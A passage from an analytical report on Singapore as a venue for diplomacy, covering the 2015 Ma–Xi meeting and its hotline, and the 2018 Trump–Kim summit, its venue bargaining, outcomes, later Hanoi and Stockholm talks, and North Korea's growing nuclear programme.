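| Taiwanese groups shut out of international activities | Beijing would handle such problems case by case, if the result did not suggest "two Chinas" | No specific arrangement at the meeting |
| An agreement on trade in goods | Both sides should speed up the talks | Negotiators settled several issues in late November; the round planned for 25 December did not take place on time |
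| Mainland travellers changing planes in Taiwan | None reported | In January 2016 Beijing allowed it for travellers from three cities |
| A hotline between the heads of the two affairs offices | The two sides could deal with this promptly | First call on 30 December 2015 |

Xi also said Taiwan was welcome to join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development bank China was setting up, as long as it did so "in an appropriate manner". Takeuchi points out that Beijing had said this before. Taiwan had already applied, and Beijing had left the application unanswered while it finalized the bank's founding agreement with other countries. Under that agreement, an applicant that does not conduct its own foreign relations needs the consent or help of the government that does, and Taipei could hardly ask Beijing for that.

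Most of the practical items were not new either. Hsia and Zhang had discussed trade in goods, representative offices and transit passengers in Guangzhou three weeks earlier, without reported progress. Ma justified raising them again by arguing that lower-level officials sometimes delay until leaders decide. The transit decision fits that argument, but the trade talks do not, because the remaining obstacles were Taiwanese farm imports and Chinese industrial tariffs, on which both sides had domestic interests to protect.

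### The hotline

DeLisle calls the hotline the most notable "near-deliverable" of the meeting, and it is also the easiest result to trace. Telephone lines already connected the deputy heads of the Mainland Affairs Council and the Taiwan Affairs Office, as well as the two semi-official bodies that had negotiated in 1993. The new line connected the heads of the two offices. Ma said in Singapore that the two sides would see how well it worked before considering anything at a higher level.

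Hsia and Zhang first used the hotline on 30 December 2015, less than eight weeks after the meeting. A spokesman for the Taiwan Affairs Office said it would ease communication on important issues and help build trust, according to the Macau Daily Times' *China, Taiwan inaugurate upgraded hotline between sides* (2015). On 16 January 2016, Taiwan's voters elected Tsai Ing-wen of the Democratic Progressive Party as president. Twelve days later, the Liberty Times reported that the Chinese side had stopped answering. Corcuff repeats this but says only that the line "appears" to have gone dead. If the report was correct, the hotline worked for about two and a half weeks, and Beijing abandoned it while Ma was still president.

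Beijing suspended the channel on 20 May, the day Tsai took office. Taipei learned of this in June, when it complained to Beijing that Cambodia had deported 25 Taiwanese to the mainland to face telephone fraud charges. An Fengshan, a spokesman for the Taiwan Affairs Office, then publicly confirmed that the "contact and communication mechanism" had been suspended, and said this was because Taiwan had not recognised the 1992 Consensus.

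Chung reports in *Beijing cuts Ma-era cross-strait communication channel with Taiwan* that An was referring to the arrangement the two affairs offices set up in 2014. That arrangement predated the Singapore meeting and covered more than the hotline. An's statement did not mention the hotline separately, but the hotline linked the heads of the same two offices and could hardly have kept working once contact between them was suspended. Routine work such as checking certificates continued, as it had during earlier breakdowns.

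Xi had told Ma that a hotline would help the two sides "avoid misjudgments" and handle urgent problems. The deportations were such a problem, but by then Beijing had made contact conditional on a statement about "one China". Ma and Xi had agreed on who the hotline would connect, but apparently had not required either side to keep it open after a change of government.

### A milestone or a closed deal

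Ma called the meeting the first step towards making such meetings normal and claimed it had created a model for leaders to meet "under conditions of equality and dignity". The staging supports part of this claim, since Xi appeared abroad beside Ma as a theoretical equal, although Beijing does not recognise the existence of Ma's government. Brown and Scott regard this as a step towards acknowledging that a separate government exists in Taiwan. Beijing tried to limit the damage by repeating that the meeting had taken place under the one-China principle.

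Tsai, then leading the presidential race, objected to the "hasty and chaotic" announcement, though not to leaders meeting, and accused Ma of limiting Taiwan's future for his own political credit. After the meeting she criticised him for accepting Beijing's one-China precondition and failing to speak up for Taiwan's democracy. Her party did not call on its supporters to protest, and the demonstrations were small.

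Ma replied that he had been open. By his own count he answered 65 questions at two press conferences, one before the meeting and one after. But both came after the two governments had settled everything. Even if the secrecy was necessary, as deLisle believes, it increased suspicion of Ma in Taiwan.

A more cynical reading is that the meeting was meant to influence the coming election. A poll Goh quoted just before the meeting had Eric Chu at 16.4 percent and Tsai at 47.1. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) commented that Xi seemed to want to remind voters what they might lose by choosing the Democratic Progressive Party. Corcuff compares the meeting to a "hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. His evidence is mostly timing. The hotline opened and the transit concession came in the last three weeks before the vote, and the hotline reportedly fell silent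 afterwards. Corcuff admits that he has no testimony from the people who negotiated the meeting. Ma denied any electoral purpose and said the summit was for "the next generation", not the next election.

Beijing had other reasons to act before Ma left office. Brown and Scott observe that a Chinese leader is expected to take relations with Taiwan further than his predecessors did, and a meeting would almost certainly have been impossible under Tsai. DeLisle adds that both leaders may have hoped to commit the next government to their version of the status quo. These reasons explain the hurry even if Xi did not think he could rescue Chu's candidacy.

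Opinion polls gave each camp something to quote. Ma cited the government's own figures, and Takeuchi compared the others.

| Poll | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Daily | 4 November | 39% supported the meeting, 53% did not |
| TVBS | 8 November | 47% supported it, 28% did not |
| United Daily News, close to the Kuomintang | 8 November | 37% satisfied with Ma's performance, 34% dissatisfied |
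| SET News, close to the Democratic Progressive Party | Shortly after the meeting | 26% satisfied with Ma's performance, 35% dissatisfied |
| Mainland Affairs Council (government) | Released 13 November | 62% supported the meeting, 26% did not |

The wording of the questions accounts for some of the spread. Apple Daily's option for opponents included the argument that Ma was about to leave office and that the next president should handle relations with China. TVBS also seems to have reached an unusually large number of Kuomintang supporters. Takeuchi concludes that people in Taiwan liked the idea of leaders meeting on equal terms but did not think highly of this meeting. In support of that view, 59 percent in the SET poll wanted regular meetings between the leaders, and 67 percent in the United Daily News poll wanted Tsai to meet Xi if she won.

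If the meeting was meant to help the Kuomintang, it failed. In SET polls, support for Tsai rose from 41.6 percent in October to 46.7 percent after the meeting, while support for Chu fell from 20.7 to 19.0 percent. In January the Kuomintang lost the presidency and its majority in parliament. Corcuff doubts that a meeting held ten weeks earlier had much effect on the vote in either direction.

### Where Xi has met the Kuomintang since

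Ma wanted the 2015 meeting to set a precedent, but no sitting president of Taiwan has met Xi since. Tsai would not accept the 1992 Consensus, and Beijing would not meet a president who rejected it, even though another host was willing. Four days after the Singapore meeting, Ma reported, Indonesia offered to host or coordinate the next one.

Xi and Ma met again in April 2024, in Beijing. Because Ma was by then a former president, he could go there without anyone having to decide what his visit implied about the status of Taiwan's government. That difficulty had led them to meet in Singapore in 2015. The South China Morning Post, looking back, described the hotline as a product of the 2015 meeting.

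The same applies to the Kuomintang's leaders in opposition. After Lien met Hu in 2005, the two parties held a regular forum on trade and culture until 2015, and once more in 2016, according to CGTN. On 10 April 2026 the Kuomintang's chairwoman, Cheng Li-wun, met Xi in Beijing. She later said they had avoided talk of "reunification", as Tong and Valentine (2026) reported in *Taiwan opposition leader says Xi meeting avoided 'reunification' talk*. Lower-level contacts have continued. On 30 November 2026 Song Tao, the head of the Taiwan Affairs Office, met a Kuomintang vice chairman, Chang Jung-kung, in Beijing. Song said that China's reunification could not be stopped, however Taiwan's politics might change, according to Xinhua's *Mainland's top Taiwan affairs official meets KMT vice chairman* (2026).

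Party visitors therefore do not need Singapore as a venue, but a sitting president probably still would, since the objections that ruled out Beijing, Taipei and an APEC summit in 2015 remain. The Asia Research Institute's *Singapore's Role as a Neutral Interpreter of China to the West* calls the city "an ideal place to start the negotiations" if China and Taiwan ever seek a rapprochement. That is plausible, but the 2015 meeting was possible because Ma accepted the 1992 Consensus, and Singapore cannot accept it on Taipei's behalf.

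## How the 2018 Trump–Kim summit came to Singapore

On 8 March 2018 Chung Eui-yong, South Korea's national security director, told Donald Trump at the White House that Kim Jong Un wanted to meet him as soon as possible. Trump accepted the same day. No sitting US president had met a North Korean leader. The two states had no diplomatic relations, and the Korean War of 1950–1953 had ended in an armistice without a peace treaty. Their officials then took two months to agree on a location.

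South Korea may have done more than carry the message. According to Baek's news report *Bolton*, John Bolton, who became Trump's national security adviser that April, wrote in his memoir *The Room Where It Happened* that Chung later came close to admitting he had suggested to Kim that he invite Trump. If Bolton is right, South Korea took a very active role in providing good offices, and the summit had a go-between before Singapore was involved.

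### Two months of bargaining over the place

Mike Pompeo, then director of the CIA, secretly visited Kim in Pyongyang around the end of March, where they discussed possible venues. In April, *Mongolia, Singapore on host city shortlist for Trump-Kim summit* (Park, 2018) relayed an account that an unnamed official had given the South Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo. The official said that North Korea wanted Trump to come to Pyongyang but the United States was reluctant, and that the negotiators had ruled out Europe and South Korea early on, which left Mongolia and Singapore.

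The Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington, and the Los Angeles Times described the other contenders when the choice became public in May.

| Site | In its favour | Against it | Basis for the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyongyang | Kim's preference | Safety "and other issues" on the US side | Unnamed official, in Park |
| Panmunjom, the truce village in the demilitarised zone between the Koreas | Both Koreas reportedly wanted it, and Trump liked the spectacle | Trump would seem to be visiting Kim, or repeating South Korea's own summit | Analysts, in the Wilson Center and the Los Angeles Times |
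| Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia | Neutral, and Kim could go by train | Far from the world's media | Analyst, in the Wilson Center |
| Sweden or Switzerland | Sweden offered its expertise; Kim had gone to school in Switzerland | Beyond the range of Kim's aircraft | Unnamed official, in Park |

China also wanted to host the summit. Neither American account explains why it did not, but the Los Angeles Times noted that Chinese officials could have monitored discussions held in Beijing, which would have made the city less appealing to American negotiators.

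Panmunjom was harder to rule out. The official in Park's report said that South Korea was already off the list, yet on 30 April Trump publicly named the Peace House and Freedom House in Panmunjom as possible sites alongside Singapore. Kim had met South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, there three days earlier. Either the official was wrong or, as seems more likely, Trump had reopened a question that the negotiators thought closed. According to the Wilson Center, Trump liked the "show biz potential" of the demilitarised zone until others persuaded him that he should not be seen visiting Kim on Kim's turf. Both buildings are on the South Korean side, so the worry was about appearances.

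Euan Graham of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that Panmunjom had another drawback, because the Americans would have had to decide when to bring Moon into the room.

Trump's advisers seem to have been more reluctant than Trump himself to have him travel to Kim. Bolton recalled that during the Singapore meeting Trump offered Kim a lift home on Air Force One, with a stop in Pyongyang, according to The Korea Times' *Bolton sees possibility of Trump meeting Kim in Pyongyang* (2026). Trump's staff talked him out of it, and Kim did not want to do it either. Bolton has become a severe critic of Trump and told the story to show him chasing publicity, but it fits what the Wilson Center wrote about Panmunjom in 2018.

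Mongolia campaigned to host the summit and advertised its neutrality. Dierkes, a scholar of the country, thought the meeting would stretch Ulaanbaatar's resources but that the city could manage, since dozens of leaders had come to an Asia–Europe summit there in 2016. The South China Morning Post's *Trump, Kim, Mongolia?* described the disappointment of Mongolians who had hoped their country would become the "Switzerland of Asia". Jargalsaikhan wrote in *The UB Dialogue at the Crossroads* that Mongolian officials, however, were probably relieved, because auditors were still reviewing spending on the 2016 summit.

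One doubt about Singapore was whether Kim would fly. He had gone to Beijing by train in March, but on 7 May he flew to the Chinese port of Dalian to see Xi Jinping, the first time in three decades that a North Korean leader had flown abroad. The choice of Singapore leaked two days later, and on 10 May Trump announced on Twitter that he and Kim would meet there on 12 June.

### Washington's reasons

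The White House publicly cited security and neutrality as its reasons for choosing Singapore, according to RSIS's *Singapore Chosen for Neutrality, Security, Says US* (2018). A White House official added that Singapore was willing to host the summit and had diplomatic relations with both the United States and North Korea.

Singapore's security rested on strict laws as well as competent police. The Christian Science Monitor's *Singapore seen as natural choice for US-North Korea summit* noted that Singapore allows demonstrations only in one 2.4-acre park and posts armed Gurkhas, recruits from Nepal, around summit venues. Some of the laws behind this order, which civil libertarians call repressive, were an advantage for two visitors who attract protesters and worry about assassins.

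The Globalist's *Why Singapore?* (2018) notes that Singapore hosts the logistics commander of the US Seventh Fleet and has built a pier that takes American aircraft carriers. Its neutrality can therefore only have meant neutrality over Korea, where it had no "historical or political baggage", according to analysts cited by RSIS.

Analysts suggested other reasons, which no American official is on record as giving. Nah Liang Tuang, a Singaporean researcher, told The Christian Science Monitor that if the site were too close to North Korea, Trump might seem to be "giving way" to Kim by making the longer journey. Singapore does not solve that problem very well, because Trump still travelled much farther than Kim, coming straight from a summit in Quebec. Duyeon Kim, a researcher in Seoul, made the better point in the Los Angeles Times that Singapore gave neither man a "home-court advantage".

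There is some evidence that Washington pressed for Singapore and Pyongyang accepted it. The economist Kim Byung-yeon reports in *Why Moon's denuclearization bid failed* that, according to Moon's memoir, the United States insisted on the city. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, also said that the Americans approached Singapore first and the North Koreans came later, according to a Ministry of Foreign Affairs transcript.

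Moon used this claim to argue that the American choice drew North Korea closer to China by forcing Kim Jong Un to borrow a Chinese aircraft. In a column sharply criticizing the memoir, Kim Byung-yeon answers that Kim Jong Un and Xi had already met twice before the summit and that relations began to recover then. That is a fair objection to Moon's conclusion, but it doesn't contradict his claim about who wanted Singapore.

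### Pyongyang's reasons

None of these accounts quotes a North Korean official on why Kim accepted Singapore. The usual explanations come from the official in Park's report, from Singapore's government and from analysts, so they are all inference or hearsay to some degree.

The most popular explanation was the range of Kim's aircraft. Park writes that it could fly 5,000 kilometres without refuelling. Stockholm is nearly 7,200 kilometres from Pyongyang and Zurich nearly 8,500, while Singapore is about 4,700. By those figures, the old Soviet-built jet could reach Singapore with little range to spare.

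Kim arrived on a Boeing 747 operated by Air China. A North Korean Ilyushin, the type of jet he would otherwise have used, landed shortly afterwards, reportedly carrying his sister, Kim Yo Jong. The Ilyushin could evidently make the trip, but Kim or his security staff preferred not to rely on it. The 747 could also have taken him to Stockholm or Zurich. Range may well explain why the negotiators dropped Europe early on, when they may not have been counting on a Chinese plane, but it is a weaker explanation for why Kim went to Singapore.

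North Korea's embassy in Singapore was probably more important. Balakrishnan was "sure" that it was one of Pyongyang's key considerations. Malcolm Cook, an analyst at a Singaporean research institute, said in The Christian Science Monitor that the North Koreans would have many logistical and protocol demands and would need their own diplomats in the city to deal with them. Both men were inferring Pyongyang's reasons, though Balakrishnan's ministry was in regular contact with the North Korean team.

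The embassy was part of a long relationship. Balakrishnan dated North Korea's recognition of Singapore's independence to 1967. The Globalist dates it to soon after Singapore's separation from Malaysia in 1965, and lists consular relations from 1969 and an embassy from 1975. Singapore's foreign minister visited North Korea in 2008, and North Korea's foreign minister visited Singapore in 2014. High-level defectors have said that senior North Koreans went to Singapore to buy luxury goods and see doctors. The Globalist concludes that this history of treating North Korea as an equal mattered more to Pyongyang than the logistics. That is an opinion, and it mostly leaves out how far relations had cooled by 2018.

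Singapore had ended visa-free entry for North Koreans in 2016 and cut off trade in 2017 to comply with UN sanctions. Chinpo Shipping, a Singaporean company, was fined $125,700 in 2016 over a shipment of weapons parts from Cuba to North Korea. Kim accepted the city anyway. Balakrishnan said this was because Singapore had "kept lines open" and been "scrupulously fair" while it enforced the sanctions.

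Singapore's North Korean embassy and its short flight from Pyongyang were useful in 2018 because North Korea had few embassies and ageing aircraft. China and the United States have neither problem, so these reasons for choosing Singapore do not apply to a meeting between them.

### Cancelled and revived

Two weeks after announcing the summit, Trump called it off. The dispute began in mid-May, when North Korea objected to a planned exercise involving American B-52 bombers and South Korean forces. *Kim Jong Un is the Real Artist of the Deal*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, recounts that Pyongyang soon made clear it was angrier about comparisons with Libya. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had given up the country's nuclear programme in 2003, and rebels killed him in 2011 after NATO intervened on their side. Bolton and other American officials kept citing Libya as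 a precedent. Kim Kye-gwan, a senior North Korean official, called the comparison "absolutely absurd" and attacked Bolton by name.

Washington cancelled the B-52 exercise, but on 21 May Vice President Mike Pence repeated the comparison with Libya. A North Korean vice foreign minister, Choe Son-hui, called Pence's remarks "ignorant and stupid". On 24 May, North Korea blew up tunnels at its nuclear test site in front of foreign journalists. That same day, Trump wrote to Kim that a meeting would be "inappropriate" given the "tremendous anger and open hostility" in Pyongyang's latest statement.

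The efforts to save the summit took place in Korea and the United States. North Korea replied mildly that it was willing to talk at any time, and on 25 May Trump said that the summit might still go ahead. Moon and Kim met unannounced at Panmunjom the next day. The Washington Diplomat's *Behind Roller-Coaster Trump-Kim Ride Is South Korea’s Quiet Activist President* (2018) reported that American officials crossed into North Korea on 27 May to prepare for the summit. Meanwhile, a team of about 30 from the White House and State Department went to Singapore to make arrangements. On 1 June a North Korean general, Kim Yong-chol, delivered a letter from Kim Jong-un to Trump at the White House, and Trump confirmed the original date.

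Bolton's memoir describes several occasions when the summit nearly collapsed, according to *John Bolton on the Summits 1* (Haggard, 2020). Singapore had to prepare for a meeting that might never take place, and had 11 days left when Trump finally confirmed it. As host, it could reduce the risk of something going wrong on the day, but it could do little about insults exchanged between Washington and Pyongyang.

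### What Singapore did

Balakrishnan spent five days in early June flying around the world. In Washington on 5 June he had lunch with Pompeo, by then secretary of state, and met Bolton. He then travelled through Beijing to Pyongyang, where he saw the foreign minister, Ri Yong-ho, and Kim Yong-nam, who held the country's highest ceremonial office. Scheduling problems kept him in Pyongyang longer than planned. On the way home, he said he had wanted to check that there were no "last-minute spoilers or difficulties".

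Beijing seems to have been only a stopover for Balakrishnan. In an interview with reporters there on 9 June, published by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he listed the people he had met in Washington and Pyongyang but mentioned no Chinese official. China's help with the summit, most importantly the aircraft, went directly to Kim.

Balakrishnan said in Washington that Singapore "did not put our hand up but we were asked", and repeated the point in Beijing. In an April report, Park described Singapore as "vying" with Mongolia but mentioned no Singaporean offer. Mongolia and Sweden did volunteer, but neither hosted the summit.

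The government closed or restricted several parts of the city from 10 to 14 June. It declared a "special event area" around the Shangri-La Hotel, where Trump stayed, and gave police extra powers in a smaller zone inside it. It later added all of Sentosa, the resort island where the two leaders met at the Capella Hotel. Aviation authorities restricted the airspace for parts of three days and slowed aircraft arriving at the main airport. Thousands of police were on duty, and the authorities banned flares and loudhailers near the venues, according to The Jakarta Post's *Singapore spent $12 million on USN.Korea summit* (2018). Police arrested five South Korean women who protested outside Kim's hotel. Singapore deported two people working for the South Korean broadcaster KBS after they trespassed at the North Korean ambassador's home.

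The government turned its Formula One pit building into a media centre, which served more than 2,500 journalists. It also took care to give the two leaders similar attention. Balakrishnan welcomed each of them at the airport, and Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong received them on successive days at the Istana, the president's official residence.

Paying for the North Korean delegation was more awkward, because North Korea was under heavy UN sanctions and the United States refused to pay for the delegation's rooms. Singapore paid, including for Kim's stay at the luxury St Regis hotel, according to a BBC report cited by The Jakarta Post. Balakrishnan compared this to the hospitality Singapore would extend on "any state visit", and said that the North Koreans had to pay some of their own costs. He also said that Singapore complied fully with the Security Council's resolutions, because a small country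 depends on international law and cannot accept that "might is right". He did not explain in that interview how the hospitality fitted with the sanctions, or whether any part of the visit needed an exemption.

Singapore did not draft or propose terms. Haggard places the real negotiation at Panmunjom, where working-level teams were trying to agree on a text. North Korean negotiators there were rejecting the American draft on 1 June, while Trump was receiving Kim Yong-chol at the White House. The teams were still talking on 11 June, when Choe and the American diplomat Sung Kim met for more than two hours at a Singapore hotel. Balakrishnan described the matter as "strictly between" the United States and North Korea.

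If an outside government influenced the wording of the joint statement that Trump and Kim signed on 12 June, it was South Korea's. The statement refers to the declaration that Kim and Moon issued at Panmunjom in April, and Haggard finds that the declaration anticipated the statement's language on nuclear weapons "to a surprising extent".

### The bill, and what Singapore wanted for it

Two days before the summit, Lee estimated that it would cost S$20 million, with about half going to security and S$5 million to the media centre. The Jakarta Post reported that some Singaporeans saw the visit as more of an annoyance than an honour, and the estimate made them more critical. Road closures and checks also disrupted life for many residents.

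Lee said Singapore was willing to bear the cost of hosting the summit. Balakrishnan promised that the government would spend "every dollar" appropriately and called the summit a contribution to world peace. On 24 June the Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported the actual cost in *MFA Spokesperson's Comments in Response to Media Queries* (2018). It was about S$16.3 million (US$12 million), nearly a fifth less than Lee had expected and roughly S$3 per resident. Security was the largest expense.

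The government acknowledged that self-interest was among its motives. Balakrishnan mentioned an "incredible branding opportunity", business for hotels and, if peace came and the UN lifted its sanctions, openings for Singaporean companies in North Korea. The Wilson Center also saw a regional benefit. Southeast Asian governments want Asian diplomacy to happen in their region, but China had told them to leave Korea to the larger powers. Singapore, which chaired the Association of Southeast Asian Nations that year, was now hosting the most famous meeting on Korea in decades.

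Graham was blunter, telling the Los Angeles Times that "Korea is ultimately a sideshow for Singapore." He said relations between the United States and China mattered most, and that Singapore would try anything that earned it credit with both. Balakrishnan's trip to Washington gives this some support. Although the summit was only a week away, by his own account much of his conversation with Pompeo and Bolton was about economics. Singapore's trade is three times the size of its economy, and during the visit he argued, "as strongly as I could", against a trade war.

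## What Trump and Kim agreed, and what became of it

The statement that Trump and Kim signed on 12 June 2018 is about 400 words long. In the White House (2018) text, Trump promises North Korea unspecified "security guarantees", and four numbered commitments follow. None of the four has a deadline or a verification step. To carry them out, the two governments agreed to hold further negotiations "at the earliest possible date", led by Mike Pompeo and an unnamed senior North Korean official.

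### The four commitments

Trump and Kim's first promise was to establish new relations between their countries. They did not specify whether this meant embassies, liaison offices or just a friendlier tone, so nobody could show that either side had broken the promise. Eight years later, the two countries still have no diplomatic relations.

They also promised to work together on a "lasting and stable peace regime" in Korea. The statement does not mention a peace treaty, which is the obvious way to end the armistice. It also gives no role to South Korea or China, although both fought in the war.

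North Korea committed to "work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", as Kim had already done with Moon Jae-in at Panmunjom in April. The United States took this to mean North Korea's weapons, but in December 2018 North Korea's state news agency said the phrase also covered the American nuclear threat to Korea. When a reporter asked Trump on the day of the summit why the text did not mention verification, he said there had been no time.

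The most concrete commitment was to recover the remains of American prisoners of war and missing soldiers. It was also the only one with any timing, since the two sides promised the "immediate repatriation" of remains already identified. But there may have been no such remains. Truthdig's *Remains From N. Korea Arrived Without Identifications* notes that North Korea had told American officials it held about 200 sets of remains, but had not identified any.

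### Weaker than the text of 2005

Thirteen years earlier, North Korea had promised more in the six-party talks with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The delegations met in Beijing for 20 days over two sessions before adopting a joint statement on 19 September 2005, according to the dates in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Six-Party Talks, Beijing, China* (2005). Scoop's *4th Round of Six-Party Talks Ends* summarises the promises on nuclear weapons and security, and PA-X (2005), a database of peace agreements, covers the rest.

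| Subject | Beijing, September 2005 | Singapore, June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea's nuclear promise | Abandon all nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes | "Work toward" denuclearisation of the peninsula |
| Inspection | Return "at an early date" to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and international safeguards | None |
| American security promise | No intention to attack or invade, with nuclear or conventional weapons | "Security guarantees", not defined |
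| Peace settlement | The parties directly concerned would negotiate it in a separate forum | Joint efforts by the two countries |
| Order of steps | "Commitment for commitment, action for action" | None |
| Next meeting | Beijing, early November 2005 | "At the earliest possible date" |

The 2005 text also left much open. Arms Control Wonk (2005), a specialist blog, described it as a statement of principles that put off the details, and quoted the American negotiator, Christopher Hill, calling verification "a key element". North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, and the six-party talks broke down in December 2008 over how to verify what it had declared.

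Better drafting would therefore not have guaranteed success in 2018. But Trump and Kim left out verification, the issue that had ended the earlier talks, so their negotiators would have to face it later.

### Exercises, remains and test sites

Trump made the largest American concession outside the statement. After the summit he announced that he would end the "war games" with South Korea, which he predicted would save "a tremendous amount of money", WHYY's *U.S. and South Korea agree to suspend upcoming military exercises indefinitely* reported. The Pentagon soon put this into effect. In *Press Statement on Military Exercises on the Korean Peninsula*, its spokesperson, Dana White, announced the indefinite suspension of Freedom Guardian, a major annual exercise, and of two smaller marine exercises due within three months. Further decisions would depend on North Korea negotiating "in good faith".

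The condition made the concession reversible. The allies also scaled down their large spring exercises in March 2019, but they resumed large-scale field training in August 2022.

North Korea handed over 55 boxes of remains on 27 July 2018, 45 days after the summit. It was the largest single handover North Korea had made and the first since 2007, according to the American Legion's *DPAA identifies remains of 25 more missing Korean War veterans*. The DPAA, the Pentagon agency that searches for missing service members, estimated from bones and DNA that the boxes held the remains of about 250 people. Lopez (2025) reported in *DPAA Provides Updates to Families of Missing in Action Personnel* that the agency had identified 100 of them as American service members by August 2025.

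This is the clearest lasting result of the summit, and it mattered to 100 families, but there was only one delivery. The agency's director, Kelly McKeague, said in 2025 that 5,300 families were still waiting for access to North Korea. He also said that all 46 countries where the agency worked cooperated with it, including China, where an American team had just spent four weeks looking for three aircraft lost in the Korean War. The agency identified its 800th missing American from that war in August 2026, but *DPAA Marks 800th Korean War Identification at Korean/Cold War Annual Government Briefing* (Tobias, 2026) shows that this soldier's remains had been in a cemetery in Hawaii.

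North Korea also took apart some of its test facilities, without any international inspection. It had blown up tunnels at its nuclear test site, Punggye-ri, before the summit. Trump said in Singapore that Kim had promised to destroy a site for testing missile engines, though the promise is not in the statement. Satellite images from July 2018 showed workers dismantling an engine test stand and other structures at Sohae, the country's main satellite launch site. By March 2019, just after the next summit, workers were rebuilding those structures.

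Punggye-ri did not stay closed either. In November 2022 Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, reported that the site "remains ready to support testing", according to Asia Business Daily's *IAEA*. Workers had rebuilt the road to one tunnel, and there was activity near another.

### Hanoi

The follow-on negotiations started badly. Pompeo went to Pyongyang in early July 2018, and after he left, North Korea's foreign ministry complained of "gangster-like" American demands. The two sides made so little progress that Trump and Kim resumed the talks themselves, in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019. Kim said at the start that 261 days had passed since Singapore and that there had been "misunderstandings" in the meantime, as the White House's *Remarks in a Meeting With Chairman of the State Affairs Commission* (2019) records.

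Officials had planned to end the Hanoi summit with a signing ceremony, according to VOA's *As Hanoi Summit Falters, Trump Sends China a Message*, but Trump left early. "Sometimes you have to walk," he told reporters, according to a White House transcript. Pompeo said the two teams had been working for weeks to prepare a "big step".

The two governments gave different accounts of what went wrong, both reported by Fortune (2019). Trump said Kim had offered to dismantle Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, and wanted all sanctions lifted in return. North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong-ho, said North Korea had asked for relief only from the sanctions in five of 11 UN resolutions, those from 2016 and 2017. Ri also said American experts could watch the permanent dismantling of the plutonium and uranium plants at Yongbyon, according to CNN's *North Korea asked for only a partial lifting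 of sanctions* (2019).

These accounts differ less than they seem to. The five resolutions included the bans on North Korea's exports of coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles, and the limits on its oil imports. Earlier resolutions mostly targeted weapons and luxury goods. Ri could therefore truthfully call the request partial, while American negotiators saw it as covering nearly all the sanctions that hurt. Yongbyon, which North Korea offered in return, was its largest nuclear site but not its only one, and Trump told reporters that the United States knew of another enrichment plant.

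At Hanoi the two sides bargained over what they had left undefined in Singapore: which facilities North Korea would give up, in what order, and in return for what. Ri's offer was more specific than anything in the 2018 statement and included a form of verification, but it was still too far from what Washington wanted.

### The border and Stockholm

On 29 June 2019, while in Japan, Trump invited Kim on Twitter to meet him at the border between the Koreas. They met at Panmunjom the next day. Trump stepped across the border and became the first sitting US president to enter North Korea (Cole, 2026, *Why the fourth Trump and Kim Jong Un summit keeps not happening*). They then talked for about 50 minutes on the South Korean side and agreed to restart working-level talks.

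Trump expected those talks within weeks, but they took more than three months to arrange. Stephen Biegun, the American envoy for North Korea, met Kim Myong-gil, a North Korean diplomat, near Stockholm on 5 October 2019. That evening Kim Myong-gil announced that the talks had broken down because the Americans had come "empty-handed". The State Department replied that the American team had brought creative ideas to the eight and a half hours of discussion. The American team had accepted a Swedish invitation to return in two weeks, but North Korea did not come back.

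### Whether the place mattered

| Date | Place | Level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2018 | Singapore | Leaders | Statement of principles |
| 27–28 February 2019 | Hanoi | Leaders | Nothing signed |
| 30 June 2019 | Panmunjom | Leaders | Agreement to resume working-level talks |
| 5 October 2019 | Stockholm | Working-level | Broke down the same day |

The Hanoi summit is the best available test of what Singapore contributed to the result in 2018. The same two leaders met in another Asian country that had diplomatic relations with both governments, hosted a North Korean embassy and could keep order in the streets. Kim travelled most of the way by train, which avoided the problem of his ageing aircraft. Trump opened his final press conference by thanking the people of Vietnam for "having treated us so well", according to the White House's *The President's News Conference in Hanoi,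 Vietnam* (2019). Neither side blamed the host for the failure.

Trump and Kim signed a statement in Singapore in 2018 but not in Hanoi in 2019, because the task had changed. In Singapore they needed only to agree on aims and could postpone everything difficult, while in Hanoi they were trying to trade a nuclear complex for sanctions relief. Neutral ground and good organisation should have helped in both cities, so they do not account for the different results.

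The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the venue, because Hanoi was the second meeting between Trump and Kim, who had put off difficult problems at the first. A summit in Hanoi in 2018 might well have produced a similar statement, and one in Singapore in 2019 would probably have failed, though neither claim can be tested.

But the other two meetings also suggest that the host did not determine whether the two sides agreed. Panmunjom had no neutral host and almost no preparation, and negotiators had tried to rule it out as a site in 2018, yet the leaders reached a modest agreement there. Sweden has an embassy in Pyongyang and looks after American interests in North Korea, which makes it more of a go-between than Singapore was. It could bring the negotiators together and invite them back, but it could not narrow the gap between them.

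The choice of site could still decide whether a meeting happened. In 2018 the two governments bargained over the site for two months, which shows that both cared where they met. But these four meetings provide no sign that the host affected what the two sides agreed.

### The nuclear programme since

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, put North Korea's arsenal at 10 to 20 warheads in January 2018. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts it at about 60, with enough material for at least 30 more and production speeding up. These estimates are uncertain because IAEA inspectors have had no access to the country since 2009. In April 2026, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi spoke of "a few dozen warheads" and a "very serious increase" in North Korea's ability to make them (Euronews, 2026).

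The IAEA has to rely on satellite images and what North Korea publishes. In June 2026 Kim visited a new two-storey building at Yongbyon, and state media released photographs of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The agency compared the photographs with satellite images and concluded that the building was a second enrichment plant with room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026) reports that an annex at Kangson, an enrichment site near Pyongyang, also seems to have started operating in January.

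North Korea is also enlarging the older enrichment plant at Yongbyon. *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that construction of the latest extension began in mid-September 2026 and that the outside was complete by late October. In Hanoi, Kim offered to give up the production facilities at Yongbyon. A similar offer today would cover more equipment there, but a smaller part of the problem if North Korea runs four enrichment facilities, as South Korea's unification minister said in 2025.

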